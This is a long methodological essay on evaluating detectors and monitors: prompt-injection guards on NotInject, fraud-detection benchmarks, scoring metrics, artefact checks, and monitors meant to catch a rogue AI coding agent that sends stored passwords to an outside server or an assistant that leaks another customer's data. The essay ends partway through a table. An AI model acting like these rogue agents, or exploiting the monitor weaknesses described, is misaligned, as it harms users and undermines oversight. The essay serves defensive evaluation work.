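The best-known set of hard legitimate cases for prompt injection is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that Li and Liu (2024) introduced in *InjecGuard*. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in ordinary requests, and selected those that ranked much higher in attacks as candidate trigger words. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and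 113 with three, and the team checked them by hand.

Li and Liu report the share of prompts that each guard classified correctly. Converted into flag rates, some of their results are:

| Guard | Ordinary harmless text flagged | NotInject flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
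| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The first four are the open prompt-injection guards of 2024, and all of them scored below 60% on NotInject. NotInject contains no attacks, so a guard that never flags anything scores 100%. Li and Liu call the four scores close to random guessing, but that is true only if guessing means flagging half of all inputs.

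PromptGuard would rank first on detection rate alone, at 97.1%. But its J is 0.24 against ordinary text and −0.02 against NotInject, so it flags harmless text containing words common in attacks at least as often as it flags attacks. ProtectAI v2's J falls from 0.35 against ordinary text to 0.05 against NotInject, while GPT-4o's barely changes, from 0.70 to 0.66.

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own guard, and its low rate on NotInject should be interpreted cautiously. To train it, they found words that an earlier version wrongly treated as attacks and had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. They did not train on NotInject itself, but they built it in nearly the same way. InjecGuard also gave the same scores as PIGuard on every input that Liu tried, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. So a guard can learn to tolerate suspicious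 words and still flag a harmless password confirmation.

NotInject can still show when a change to a detector causes more false positives. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adding a component that recognises synonyms raised the false positives on NotInject from three to thirteen. Prompts such as a request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration triggered the component.

### The 2026 results, and what a zero means

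Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight guards and split the false positives by the number of trigger words:

| Guard | One trigger | Two triggers | Three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
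| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column has 113 prompts, so one prompt is 0.88%. Granite Guardian went from two false positives to six and then twelve, which looks like a real sensitivity to trigger words. The other increases are at most four prompts.

These rates are far lower than those of 2024, but they do not establish that guards have solved the problem. All eight guards screen for harmful content such as violence and hate speech. A prompt that tells an assistant to ignore its instructions may contain no such content, so a guard could score zero on NotInject even if it detected no injections. Lek and colleagues do not report how often these guards detect injections.

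Llama Guard 3 appears in both studies, with one false positive out of 339 in each. It caught 28.3% of the attacks in the 2024 study, so its J against NotInject is about 0.28. That is less than half of GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o wrongly flagged 45 prompts.

ShieldGemma's zero may have a similar explanation. Lek and colleagues tested three sizes of it on mixtures of harmful and harmless text, and two had an average F1 of about 0.35, mostly, it seems, because they seldom flagged anything. The NotInject results don't specify which size was tested. LLaDA-Guard, which the team built, had the best average F1 on the mixtures of harmful and harmless text, 0.85. That supports the team's claim that it doesn't detect harmful content by flagging every suspicious word, but it doesn't show whether LLaDA-Guard detects injections.

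### Frauds by parties who are who they claim to be

Some detectors look for impostors, and a test with only impostors in it will flatter them. Agentic Commerce Bench, the September 2026 benchmark in which Srivastava and Paul tested their employer's own detectors, has twenty classes of fraud. In six of them the counterparty is exactly who it claims to be. It has the right web domain and the right payment address, and in most of the six it delivers what the buyer ordered, but it takes more money than it should:

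- overcharging against its own quoted price
- charging some buyers more than others
- adding a fee for nothing
- revealing the price in instalments, known as drip pricing
- provoking retries so that the buyer pays twice
- charging full price for a cheaper version of the service

All of these pass an identity check. Srivastava and Paul calibrated their detectors to send at most 10% of clean traffic to review, and the detectors flagged 6.5% of clean sessions in the test set. They flagged no larger a share of sessions in eight of the twenty classes, and four of those eight are in the list above.

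Choosing different classes of fraud could therefore produce nearly any TPR. The same detectors caught about 99% of sessions with identity mismatches, reused payment identifiers or provoked retries, but about 3% of those with overcharging, price discrimination or phantom fees. With around 30 sessions per class, each class's rate is uncertain by up to 19 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. A report should give the TPR and the number of cases for each kind of fraud.

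Not all twenty classes belong in a test of counterparties. Some concern the purchasing agent's own conduct, such as planning to evade a spending limit. An operator would want to catch that too, but including those cases in the TPR for adversarial counterparties would give the detector credit for a different skill. Srivastava and Paul sort losses by who caused them (the counterparty, the agent's owner, an outsider or nobody), which is a sensible place to start.

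### Labelling hard bargains, mistakes and fraud

Price discrimination also shows why labels need written rules. Airlines charge passengers different fares for the same flight, and few people would call it fraud. A workable rule is to base the label on what the counterparty knows and does, however unpleasant the result is for the buyer:

| Conduct | Label |
|---|---|
| Opens with an extreme offer, hides its limit, sets a real deadline or walks away | Legitimate |
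| Charges twice because of a software fault, or misquotes a price by accident | Error, reported separately |
| Knowingly misstates or hides something the other side relies on, or takes more than they agreed | Adversarial |

Bluffs are borderline cases. A seller who invents a rival buyer is lying to get a better price, so the seller counts as adversarial under the rule, but many negotiators would find the bluff acceptable. The test's author should decide how to treat such cases before anyone labels a case, and certainly before seeing which decision improves the detector's score.

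Errors need their own category because catching them is useful even though nobody acted in bad faith, so Srivastava and Paul put accidental losses in a separate group. Their detectors caught every session in which a seller provoked a double payment, but the signal responsible also fired on 410 of 411 accidental double payments. If those accidents counted as legitimate, J for this class would be 0.002, because the signal reliably detects duplicate payments whether or not the seller provoked them.

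British banks face a similar labelling problem. They must refund many customers whom a fraudster tricked into making a payment, but not customers whose complaint is a private dispute with a trader. In its guidance *Supporting the identification of APP scams and civil disputes* (2024), the Payment Systems Regulator draws the line at criminal fraud or dishonesty, but concedes that telling the two apart may be hard in practice. According to *APP fraud*, a note on the guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a bank that calls a claim a civil dispute bears the burden of proof and must keep a record of its reasoning.

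A benchmark has no obvious reason to copy the burden of proof, which exists to protect victims, but the written record is worth copying. Two people should label each case independently, each giving a reason. If they still disagree after discussion, the case should be marked as disputed.

Deleting the disputed cases makes the test easier. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* illustrates spectrum bias this way, dropping 241 blood samples with intermediate antibody readings and keeping 615 clear-cut ones. Fraud-R1's removal of ambiguous frauds may have had a similar effect.

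It is better to leave the disputed cases out of the main figures but show how much they could change the results. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 adversarial parties, 10 of 100 legitimate ones and 12 of 20 disputed ones. Without the disputed cases, J is 0.70. If the detector was wrong about all 20 disputed parties, so that the 12 it flagged were legitimate and the 8 it cleared were adversarial, TPR is 80/108, FPR is 22/112 and J is 0.54. If it was right about all 20, J is 0.73. Another detector with a J of 0.65 on the undisputed cases might therefore be better.

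### The most that any detector could score

A poor score counts against a detector only if the evidence in the test would let anyone do better. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) checks this with a classical bound that takes only a few lines to derive.

Let P₁(x) be the probability that an adversarial party presents evidence x, and P₀(x) the probability that a legitimate party does. A detector with a fixed rule flags some set A of possible evidence. Its TPR is P₁(A) and its FPR is P₀(A), so

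J = P₁(A) − P₀(A)

The *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest value this difference can take for any set A. It also equals half the sum of |P₁(x) − P₀(x)| over all x. J therefore cannot exceed TV, and since balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

A detector that makes random choices has a J equal to the average J of several fixed rules, so it can't exceed the limit either. A detector reaches the limit by flagging every x that is more likely to come from an adversarial party than from a legitimate one.

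For example, suppose a test shows only how a seller wants to be paid and how old the account is:

| Evidence shown | Per 100 legitimate | Per 100 adversarial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, old account | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Card, new account | 25 | 20 | −5 |
| Bank transfer, old account | 15 | 20 | +5 |
| Bank transfer, new account | 10 | 50 | +40 |

The absolute differences add up to 90, so TV is 0.45 and no detector can have an expected balanced accuracy above 0.725. Flagging everyone who wants a bank transfer reaches that limit, with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.25. A more capable model would do no better if it saw only these two facts. It might do much better if it also saw whether the name on the bank account matches the seller's.

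When the total variation distance (TV) between legitimate and adversarial inputs is zero, every detector has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. The opening message of a wrong-number scam may come close to this. Srivastava and Paul deliberately include a class of this kind, in which a seller delivers a cheaper version of the service and nothing in the detectors' input reveals it. The detectors should therefore flag these sessions about as often as clean ones, and they flagged 4% of them, compared with 6.5% of clean sessions.

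The limit is hard to calculate for free text. Nearly every message in a test is unique, so counting identical messages shows no overlap between the two groups and gives a TV of 1, which would allow even a perfect score. If the author knows how often each fact behind the cases occurs in each group, it is more useful to calculate TV from those facts, as in the table. If a detector then scores well above the limit, and luck can't explain it, the messages must contain some clue that isn't in the table.

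### Clues that the author left by accident

Such a clue is an *artefact* if it comes from how someone built the test and would not help in real use. For example, the fraudulent messages might all be longer, share a template, or come from a different language model. In the scam test by Lu, Butler and colleagues, a detector could have scored well just by distinguishing Reddit screenshots from casual chat.

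One way to find artefacts is to train a simple classifier on half the cases, using features that ought to be irrelevant, such as message length, number of turns and template, and test it on the rest. If its balanced accuracy is clearly above 0.5, the cases need rewriting. Srivastava and Paul run a check like this with session length, payment count and summaries of the amounts, and their software does not build the benchmark if any fraud class fails. They also require the features that a fraud is meant to change, such as price, to have overlapping values in fraudulent and clean traffic, so that no threshold separates the two perfectly.

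Asking a language model whether the cases look fair is less safe. Xu's benchmark tests whether a monitor can tell that an assistant has given a user another customer's data. The first version had a handwritten pair of values for each of 40 kinds of personal data, one belonging to the user and one to somebody else. The monitor saw only one value from each pair, and nothing about that value was supposed to reveal whose it was. Two leading language models reviewed all 40 pairs and found no problems.

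A *sign test* did find one. It counts how often a feature points the same way across pairs and compares the count with what fair coin tosses would give. In 28 pairs, the two values could be compared by size, date or rank, and the other customer's value was larger, later or higher in rank in 25 of them. The probability of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ with a fair coin. A monitor could therefore beat chance by treating large numbers and late dates as suspicious.

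Xu fixed this by drawing each pair at random from a pool of similar values and tossing a coin to decide which belonged to the user. Three of the study's findings then no longer held. One was that models that could look up the user's true value reached 90% balanced accuracy. They had been relying on the size of the number instead of the record, and their accuracy after the correction was 68.2%.

The same precaution works for matched pairs of counterparties. Test writers can create two company names, two delivery dates and two styles of greeting, and assign them to the fraudulent and legitimate counterparties by coin flip. They can then run the sign test on length, price and other features that are easy to count. With twenty such features, about one will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so a single mild imbalance doesn't justify discarding the set.

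## Scoring yes-or-no flags, with base rates and costs

Running a detector on all the test cases gives four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). Most reports combine these into a single score. A detector that flags everyone can rank first or last, depending on which score is used and what share of the cases are adversarial.

### Six scores for the same four detectors

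Suppose one detector flags everyone, another flags nobody, and two more, A and B, have some skill. Detector A has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.95 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.60, close to the averages for the security-first prompt in PhishNChips. Detector B has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10.

Besides precision, J and balanced accuracy, three scores are common:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct.
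- *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between flags and true labels, with both written as 0 or 1.

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

With equal numbers of adversarial and legitimate counterparties, the results are:

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC | J | Balanced accuracy |
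|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flag none | 0.500 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.675 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.850 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

(For the first two detectors the MCC formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.)

B comes first on all six. Now suppose that 90% of the test cases are adversarial and the detectors behave exactly as before:

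| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC | J | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flag none | 0.100 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.895 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.810 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Flagging everyone now has the highest accuracy and the highest F1, and B scores lowest on both among the three detectors that flag anybody. Flagging everyone would still beat B in a less lopsided mix, on F1 once more than 78% of the cases are adversarial and on accuracy once more than 82% are. A test author who finds frauds easier to collect than honest messages could pass those thresholds unintentionally, and in Fraud-R1 every case is adversarial.

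Accuracy fails in the other direction when frauds are rare. If one case in a hundred is adversarial, a classifier that flags nobody has an accuracy of 0.99, while B has 0.90. Both failures occur because accuracy depends mostly on how the classifier handles the larger group.

Precision leaves out the frauds that got away. A detector that flags one blatant fraud and clears everyone else has a precision of 1.

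### F1 and the honest parties it leaves out

F1 leaves out true negatives, so a detector gets the same score whether it correctly clears ten honest sellers or ten million, if its other counts stay the same.

This matters for anyone who adjusts a detector to raise its F1. Suppose a detector flags at random with probability *p*, and a share π of the test cases is adversarial. Putting the average counts into the formula gives

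F1 = 2π*p* / (π + *p*)

which keeps rising until *p* = 1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves the general result: if a classifier gives every example the same score, the threshold that maximises its expected F1 flags every example. So if the suspicion scores carry no information, tuning for F1 produces universal suspicion.

Something similar can happen to a detector with a little skill. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors meant to flag an AI coding agent when it goes rogue, for instance by sending stored passwords to an outside server. The agent is the operator's own and not a counterparty, but the arithmetic is the same. One monitor, StaticGuard, checks each action against 847 text patterns. In a test on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, it flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs and 77.8% of the clean ones.

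StaticGuard's F1 was 0.65, higher than the coin-flip baseline's 0.50 in the same comparison but lower than the 0.67 that flagging all 216 runs would have given. StaticGuard's J was 0.08.

A report that uses F1 should therefore list the F1 of flagging everyone, which is 2π/(1 + π), next to the detector's own. Calculating F1 again with legitimate parties as the positive class also helps. On the 90% adversarial set, the F1 of flagging everyone then drops from 0.95 to 0, while B's drops from 0.88 to 0.49.

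### J or the Matthews coefficient

A detector's J and balanced accuracy are the same in both tables. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which recommends J for evaluating language models used as judges, adds that J reflects how well a judge preserves real differences in prevalence. The same holds for counterparties. The share of counterparties that a detector flags is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × J

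So if 10% of sellers on one marketplace are frauds and 30% on another, the flag rates will differ by 20 points times J. B flags 17% and 31%, a gap of 14 points. A flags 63.5% and 70.5%, a gap of 7. With a J of zero, the two marketplaces would look identical. (This assumes that the frauds and honest sellers on each site are equally hard to tell apart.)

In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) warn that accuracy and F1 can look far too good on imbalanced data, whereas the MCC is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) rank it above J as well.

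J and the MCC have the same numerator, TP × TN − FP × FN, so they always match on whether a detector has any skill, but they can differ on how much. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* states that the MCC is the geometric mean of J and *markedness*, which is precision plus the share of cleared parties that are honest, minus one. On the 90% adversarial set, B clears 270 of every 1,000 parties, and only 90 of those are honest. Its markedness is therefore 0.32, which lowers its MCC to 0.47.

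B did nothing differently to earn that drop. *Mind your prevalence!* makes the dependence explicit by writing the MCC in terms of TPR, specificity and prevalence, and derives a balanced version. With equal groups the formula simplifies to

MCC = J / √[1 − (TPR + FPR − 1)²]

which stays close to J unless the detector leans heavily towards flagging or towards clearing.

The case for the MCC is strongest when the test has the same base rate as real use, because its precision component then estimates the share of an operator's flags that will be correct. Few fraud tests match the real base rate. J is safer for comparing detectors across tests with different base rates.

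J's weakness is that it weights TPR and FPR equally, so a one-point rise in FPR cancels out a one-point gain in TPR. With a base rate of 1%, that gain catches one more fraud in every 10,000 counterparties, while the rise in FPR flags 99 more honest parties.

### A steep penalty for false positives

For PhishNChips, Litvak wanted a score in which extra recall could not buy back a high FPR. He argues that an agent which blocks one legitimate email in five is unusable however much phishing it stops. His score is

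Safetility = TPR² / (1 + (FPR/τ)⁵)

where τ is a limit on the FPR, which he sets at 10% for email. At half the limit, the denominator is 1.03 and the penalty barely registers. At the limit the denominator is 2, which halves the score, and at twice the limit it is 33.

GPT-5.2 with the balanced prompt had a TPR of 0.815, an FPR of 0.222 and a J of 0.59. Its FPR is 2.22 times the limit, and 2.22⁵ is about 53.9, so its Safetility is 0.664/54.9, or 0.012. Grok 4.1 Fast, with the domain check that leans towards blocking, had a TPR of 0.967 and an FPR of 0.050. Its FPR is half the limit, and 0.5⁵ is about 0.031, so its Safetility is 0.935/1.031, or 0.907, the highest of the 110 combinations of model and prompt. A detector that flags everyone has a Safetility of 0.00001.

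The limit has a large effect on the ranking, even between good detectors. GPT-5.2 with another version of the domain check had a TPR of 0.934 and an FPR of 0.020. Its J of 0.914 practically ties with Grok's 0.917. Their Safetility depends on τ:

| Limit τ | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 8% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.44 |

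The order reverses at a limit of about 8.4%. Litvak advises organisations to set their own limit based on their costs, and suggests fraud prevention may need a lower one than email. That's reasonable, but it means a published Safetility ranking may not hold for anyone with a different limit.

Far above the limit, Safetility also stops measuring skill. With τ at 10%, random flagging can score at most 0.5%, which it reaches by flagging 9.2% of all items. The bare-task prompt in PhishNChips also scored 0.5%, even though its average J of 0.34 shows that the models did clearly better than chance.

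A simple cap on the FPR provides most of the benefit of Safetility. The tester rules out any detector with an FPR above, say, 5% and ranks the rest by TPR. Grok comes first with a cap of 10% and GPT-5.2 with a cap of 4%, so the choice of limit still matters, but its effect is easy to see. The drawback is that one more false positive can disqualify a detector. On a test with 200 honest cases, a detector with 10 false positives passes a 5% cap, but one with 11 fails. Safetility changes more gradually, which is an advantage when the FPR is uncertain. With either method, the tester should choose the limit before seeing any results and publish the TPR and FPR too, so that others can apply their own limits.

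### How many of the flags are right

An operator who has to act on flags will want to know how many of them are right. That is precision at the base rate met in use:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The best all-round monitor in StepShield was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with a structured safety prompt. It flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones. Felicia and colleagues also tried the prompt with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was more reluctant to flag. These are the precisions at three base rates:

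| Monitor | TPR | FPR | J | Precision at 50% | at 8.1% | at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| StaticGuard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The middle figure, 8.1%, is the share of rogue runs among the 7,935 in StepShield's main test set. At that base rate, about 40% of GPT-4.1-mini's flags would be wrong, compared with about 85% at a base rate of 1%.

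The two language models also show what J's even trade can mean in practice. At a 1% base rate, GPT-4.1-mini would catch about 7 more rogue runs in every 10,000 than o4-mini and wrongly flag about 465 more clean ones. J puts it slightly ahead anyway. The MCC at that base rate is 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 for o4-mini. (The 0.9% is a single clean run out of 108, so o4-mini's lead is less certain than it looks.)

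All these precisions are projections that Felicia and colleagues calculated by putting the TPR and FPR from the 216 runs into the formula. On a larger set of 639 matched pairs, the GPT-4.1-mini monitor flagged only 62% of the rogue runs and 36.4% of the clean ones, so its precision would be 0.13 at a base rate of 8.1% and under 0.02 at 1%. They trust the smaller set more because the larger one shares its templates with their development data, which they say made its clean runs artificially hard for the language model. It's not obvious why shared templates should matter so much to a model they didn't train on those runs. Until someone explains the gap between the two sets, 0.60 seems more like a best case than an estimate.

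A flag on a rogue run can also be right by luck. StepShield marks the step in each rogue run where the agent first breaks the rules. StaticGuard's first flag came five steps before that on average, when there was nothing yet to catch. Of the rogue runs it caught, only 23% were first flagged at the marked step or within three steps after it. Flagging at a random step would have given 24%, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 89%. Tests in which a counterparty sends several messages can use the same check if the test's author marks the first message that reveals the fraud and reports earlier flags separately.

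### Precision when a test finds no false positives

Half the flags are right when FPR = TPR × π/(1 − π), which follows from setting precision to one half in the formula. If one counterparty in a hundred is adversarial, even a detector that catches every one of them needs an FPR of about 1% for half its flags to be right, and a small test can't establish an FPR that low.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, deals with this by reporting a lower bound on precision. He tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for harm, on 2,332 synthetic cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages. The harmless cases include genuine bank warnings, real job offers, and copies of harmful messages with the harmful part removed. In English, the service flagged none of the harmless cases in the payment-fraud and romance-scam sets. A naive calculation would therefore give a precision of 100%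 at any base rate.

But each set had fewer than 120 harmless English cases. With no false positives in that many, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR still runs up to 3.2%. Tuzhykov puts that upper limit into the precision formula together with the lower limit for recall:

| Category | Recall | FPR (95% interval) | Precision at least, at 1% | at 5% | at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0% (0–3.2%) | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
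| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0% (0–3.2%) | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% | 1.7% (0.5–6.1%) | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% (1.8–9.6%) | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |

So even with no false positives on harmless payment messages, four out of five flags could still be wrong at a base rate of 1%. This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes unfavorable values for both rates at once. For social engineering, where there were some false positives, the observed rates give a precision of about 18% at the same base rate, roughly double the bound for that category.

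Ordinary messages should also be easier to clear than these hard ones. But Tuzhykov warns that the figures may be optimistic for platforms whose traffic is mostly about money, dating or games, and a purchasing agent's messages are mostly about money. In a small control set written by a language model that had written none of the other cases, recall was only 67.9% and the service flagged 2 of 26 harmless messages.

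The labels don't quite match a test of counterparties either. A victim who describes a scam in progress counts as a harmful case, because a moderator should hear about it. For messages from the perpetrators themselves, recall across all languages and categories was 95.1%. (The vendor engaged the company that commissioned and funded the study. Tuzhykov says that the vendor had no editorial control.)

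### Whether a detector is worth its mistakes

Precision tells an operator how many flags are wrong, but an operator may happily accept nine wrong flags to stop one ruinous fraud. Deciding that takes costs. Let c_miss be the cost of missing an adversarial counterparty and c_false the cost of flagging a legitimate one. The average cost per counterparty is

π × c_miss × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × c_false × FPR

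Dividing by π × c_miss, which doesn't depend on the detector, leaves

(1 − TPR) + R × FPR, where R = (1 − π) c_false / (π c_miss)

On this scale, flagging nobody costs 1 and flagging everyone costs R. A detector is cheaper than flagging nobody only if

TPR / FPR > R

and cheaper than flagging everyone only if

(1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR) < R

The two ratios are 8 and 0.22 for B, and 1.58 and 0.125 for A. Suppose that 1% of counterparties are adversarial. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false flag, R is 1.98. If it costs 1,000 times as much, R is 0.099. Here are the total costs for 10,000 counterparties, counting each false flag as 1:

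| Policy | A miss costs 50 | A miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Flag everyone | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| A | 6,190 | 10,940 |
| B | 1,990 | 20,990 |

At 50 to 1, B is by far the best option, and using A is worse than flagging no one. At 1,000 to 1, flagging everyone beats both detectors, and A beats B.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, flagging a party is worthwhile when its chance of being adversarial is above 1/51, or about 2%. Only 1.6% of the parties A flags are adversarial, so its flags aren't worth acting on. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Among the parties B clears, 0.22% are adversarial, so even they are too risky to let through.

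Doctors set treatment thresholds in the same way. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so patients should have the procedure only if their risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, calculates a *net benefit* at each threshold and counts a classifier as useful only if it beats both treating every patient and treating none. This is the same test, because net benefit in the notation used here is π × (TPR − R × FPR).

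When R = 1, the part of the last formula in brackets is J, so ranking detectors by J assumes that R = 1. This means that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false flag at a base rate of 1%, and the same as a false flag at 50%.

An operator who can't put a figure on a missed fraud can still work out where the best choice changes. For these four policies, the answer depends on the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false flag:

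| Cheapest policy | R | Cost ratio at a 1% base rate | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | above 8 | below 12 | below 1.1 |
| B | 0.3 to 8 | 12 to 330 | 1.1 to 30 |
| A | 0.125 to 0.3 | 330 to 792 | 30 to 72 |
| Flag everyone | below 0.125 | above 792 | above 72 |

B is the best choice over a wide range of costs, so a rough guess is often good enough.

Treating everyone with suspicion, then, can be the right policy. Airports scan every passenger's bag, but that doesn't show that the staff can spot smugglers. Likewise, flagging everyone doesn't show that a detector can spot adversaries. If a detector's J is zero, both of its ratios equal 1. It would beat both of the policies that need no detector only if R were both below 1 and above 1, which is impossible. Any detector with a positive J beats both policies for some range of R. An operator who concludes that every seller deserves suspicion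 can save the price of the detector and require, say, escrow from all of them.

The calculation assumes that every false flag has the same cost, which is doubtful when the agent flags nearly everyone. The first hundred flagged sellers may take up some of the reviewers' time, as in Agentic Commerce Bench, where flagged sessions go to review. If the agent flags all 10,000, it has no sellers left to buy from. The cost of a false flag also depends on what happens after the flag. An extra identity check costs much less than a refusal to trade, so an agent that does both needs a separate R for each.

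### Counting the deals

Instead of guessing how much harm errors do, a tester can let the agent act on its suspicions and measure what happens. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) does this with a negotiation game called TASMAN. Five language-model agents negotiate five issues in a project, such as its budget and location. One of them secretly wants the talks to fail. A deal needs four of the five votes, so the saboteur can't block it alone. Every game has at least one deal that is good enough for all four honest parties.

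The same agents play 20 games in a row. After each game, every agent rates how much it trusts each of the others, and only those ratings carry over to the next game. An agent gets credit for identifying the saboteur if it rates the saboteur below every honest party. Ties don't count, so an agent that distrusts everyone equally gets no credit.

By the fifth game in the main setting, agents identified the saboteur in 82.5–100% of their assessments, depending on the model and the method of rating. The deals didn't follow. These are the shares of games that ended in agreement, over 200 games per condition, when the agents chose their own criteria for trust:

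| What the agents had | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No trust ratings | 47.0% | 41.5% |
| Their own ratings | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| Their own ratings, with advice on using them | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| The advice, with every rating fixed at 0.5 | 41.5% | 36.5% |
| The advice, with random ratings | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Gemini identified the saboteur about 98% of the time but reached exactly as many deals as it did without ratings. Grok was worse at identifying the saboteur but gained 12 points when it had both ratings and advice. In a second setting with fewer hard bargainers, Grok gained 23 points and Gemini gained 16. Ratings without advice produced no significant gain in either setting.

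The last two rows are the most useful for a test of suspicion. The advice had no reliable effect for agents whose ratings carried no information about who the saboteur was, so Grok's gain must depend on knowing whom to distrust rather than just on talking about trust.

Most failed games were near misses, in which one honest hard bargainer voted no along with the saboteur. Around 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust ratings in the main setting fit this pattern. The bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's certain "no" made its own vote decisive.

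Sometimes the distrust was directed at the wrong party. When Gemini rated trust with a fixed rubric, only 27–30% of its votes on proposals from parties it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals. Most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers, whom a detector is likely to confuse with adversaries.

The agreement rate is a counter-metric here, because an agent that distrusts everyone will vote down good deals. But it needs a second metric alongside it, because GPT-5.4 Mini with its reasoning turned off reached agreement in 99.5% of games, largely by accepting offers worse than no deal. Sarker and colleagues therefore also report how much the honest parties gained over walking away, counting failed talks as zero.

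Every game in TASMAN has exactly one saboteur, which leaves out games with no saboteur, the most important case for wrongful suspicion. In a game with five honest parties, somebody would still get the lowest rating. Adding such games would show whether the agents then turn against the toughest honest bargainer, and how many deals fail as a result.

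## Scoring graded suspicion without a fixed threshold

A purchasing agent may clear one seller without hesitation and another only narrowly, but a yes-or-no flag records both in the same way. If the detector instead gives each counterparty a *suspicion score*, a tester can check how well it ranks them and how it would do at any threshold. There are several ways to get such a score from a language model:

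- Ask the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the counterparty is adversarial.
- Ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability that the model gives to the token "yes", divided by the total for "yes" and "no". Not every provider reveals these numbers, and a model that reasons at length first tends to end up near 0 or 1.
- Ask the same question ten times with random sampling switched on, and take the share of runs that end in a flag. Ten runs allow only eleven different scores.
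- In a long exchange, count the messages or rounds that the detector flags.

These methods can rank the same sellers differently, so a report should name the one it used.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a detector gives five adversarial sellers the scores 9, 8, 8, 6 and 4, and five legitimate sellers 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Lowering the threshold one point at a time gives

| Flag a score of | TPR | FPR | J |
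|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or more | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 or more | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 7 or more | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
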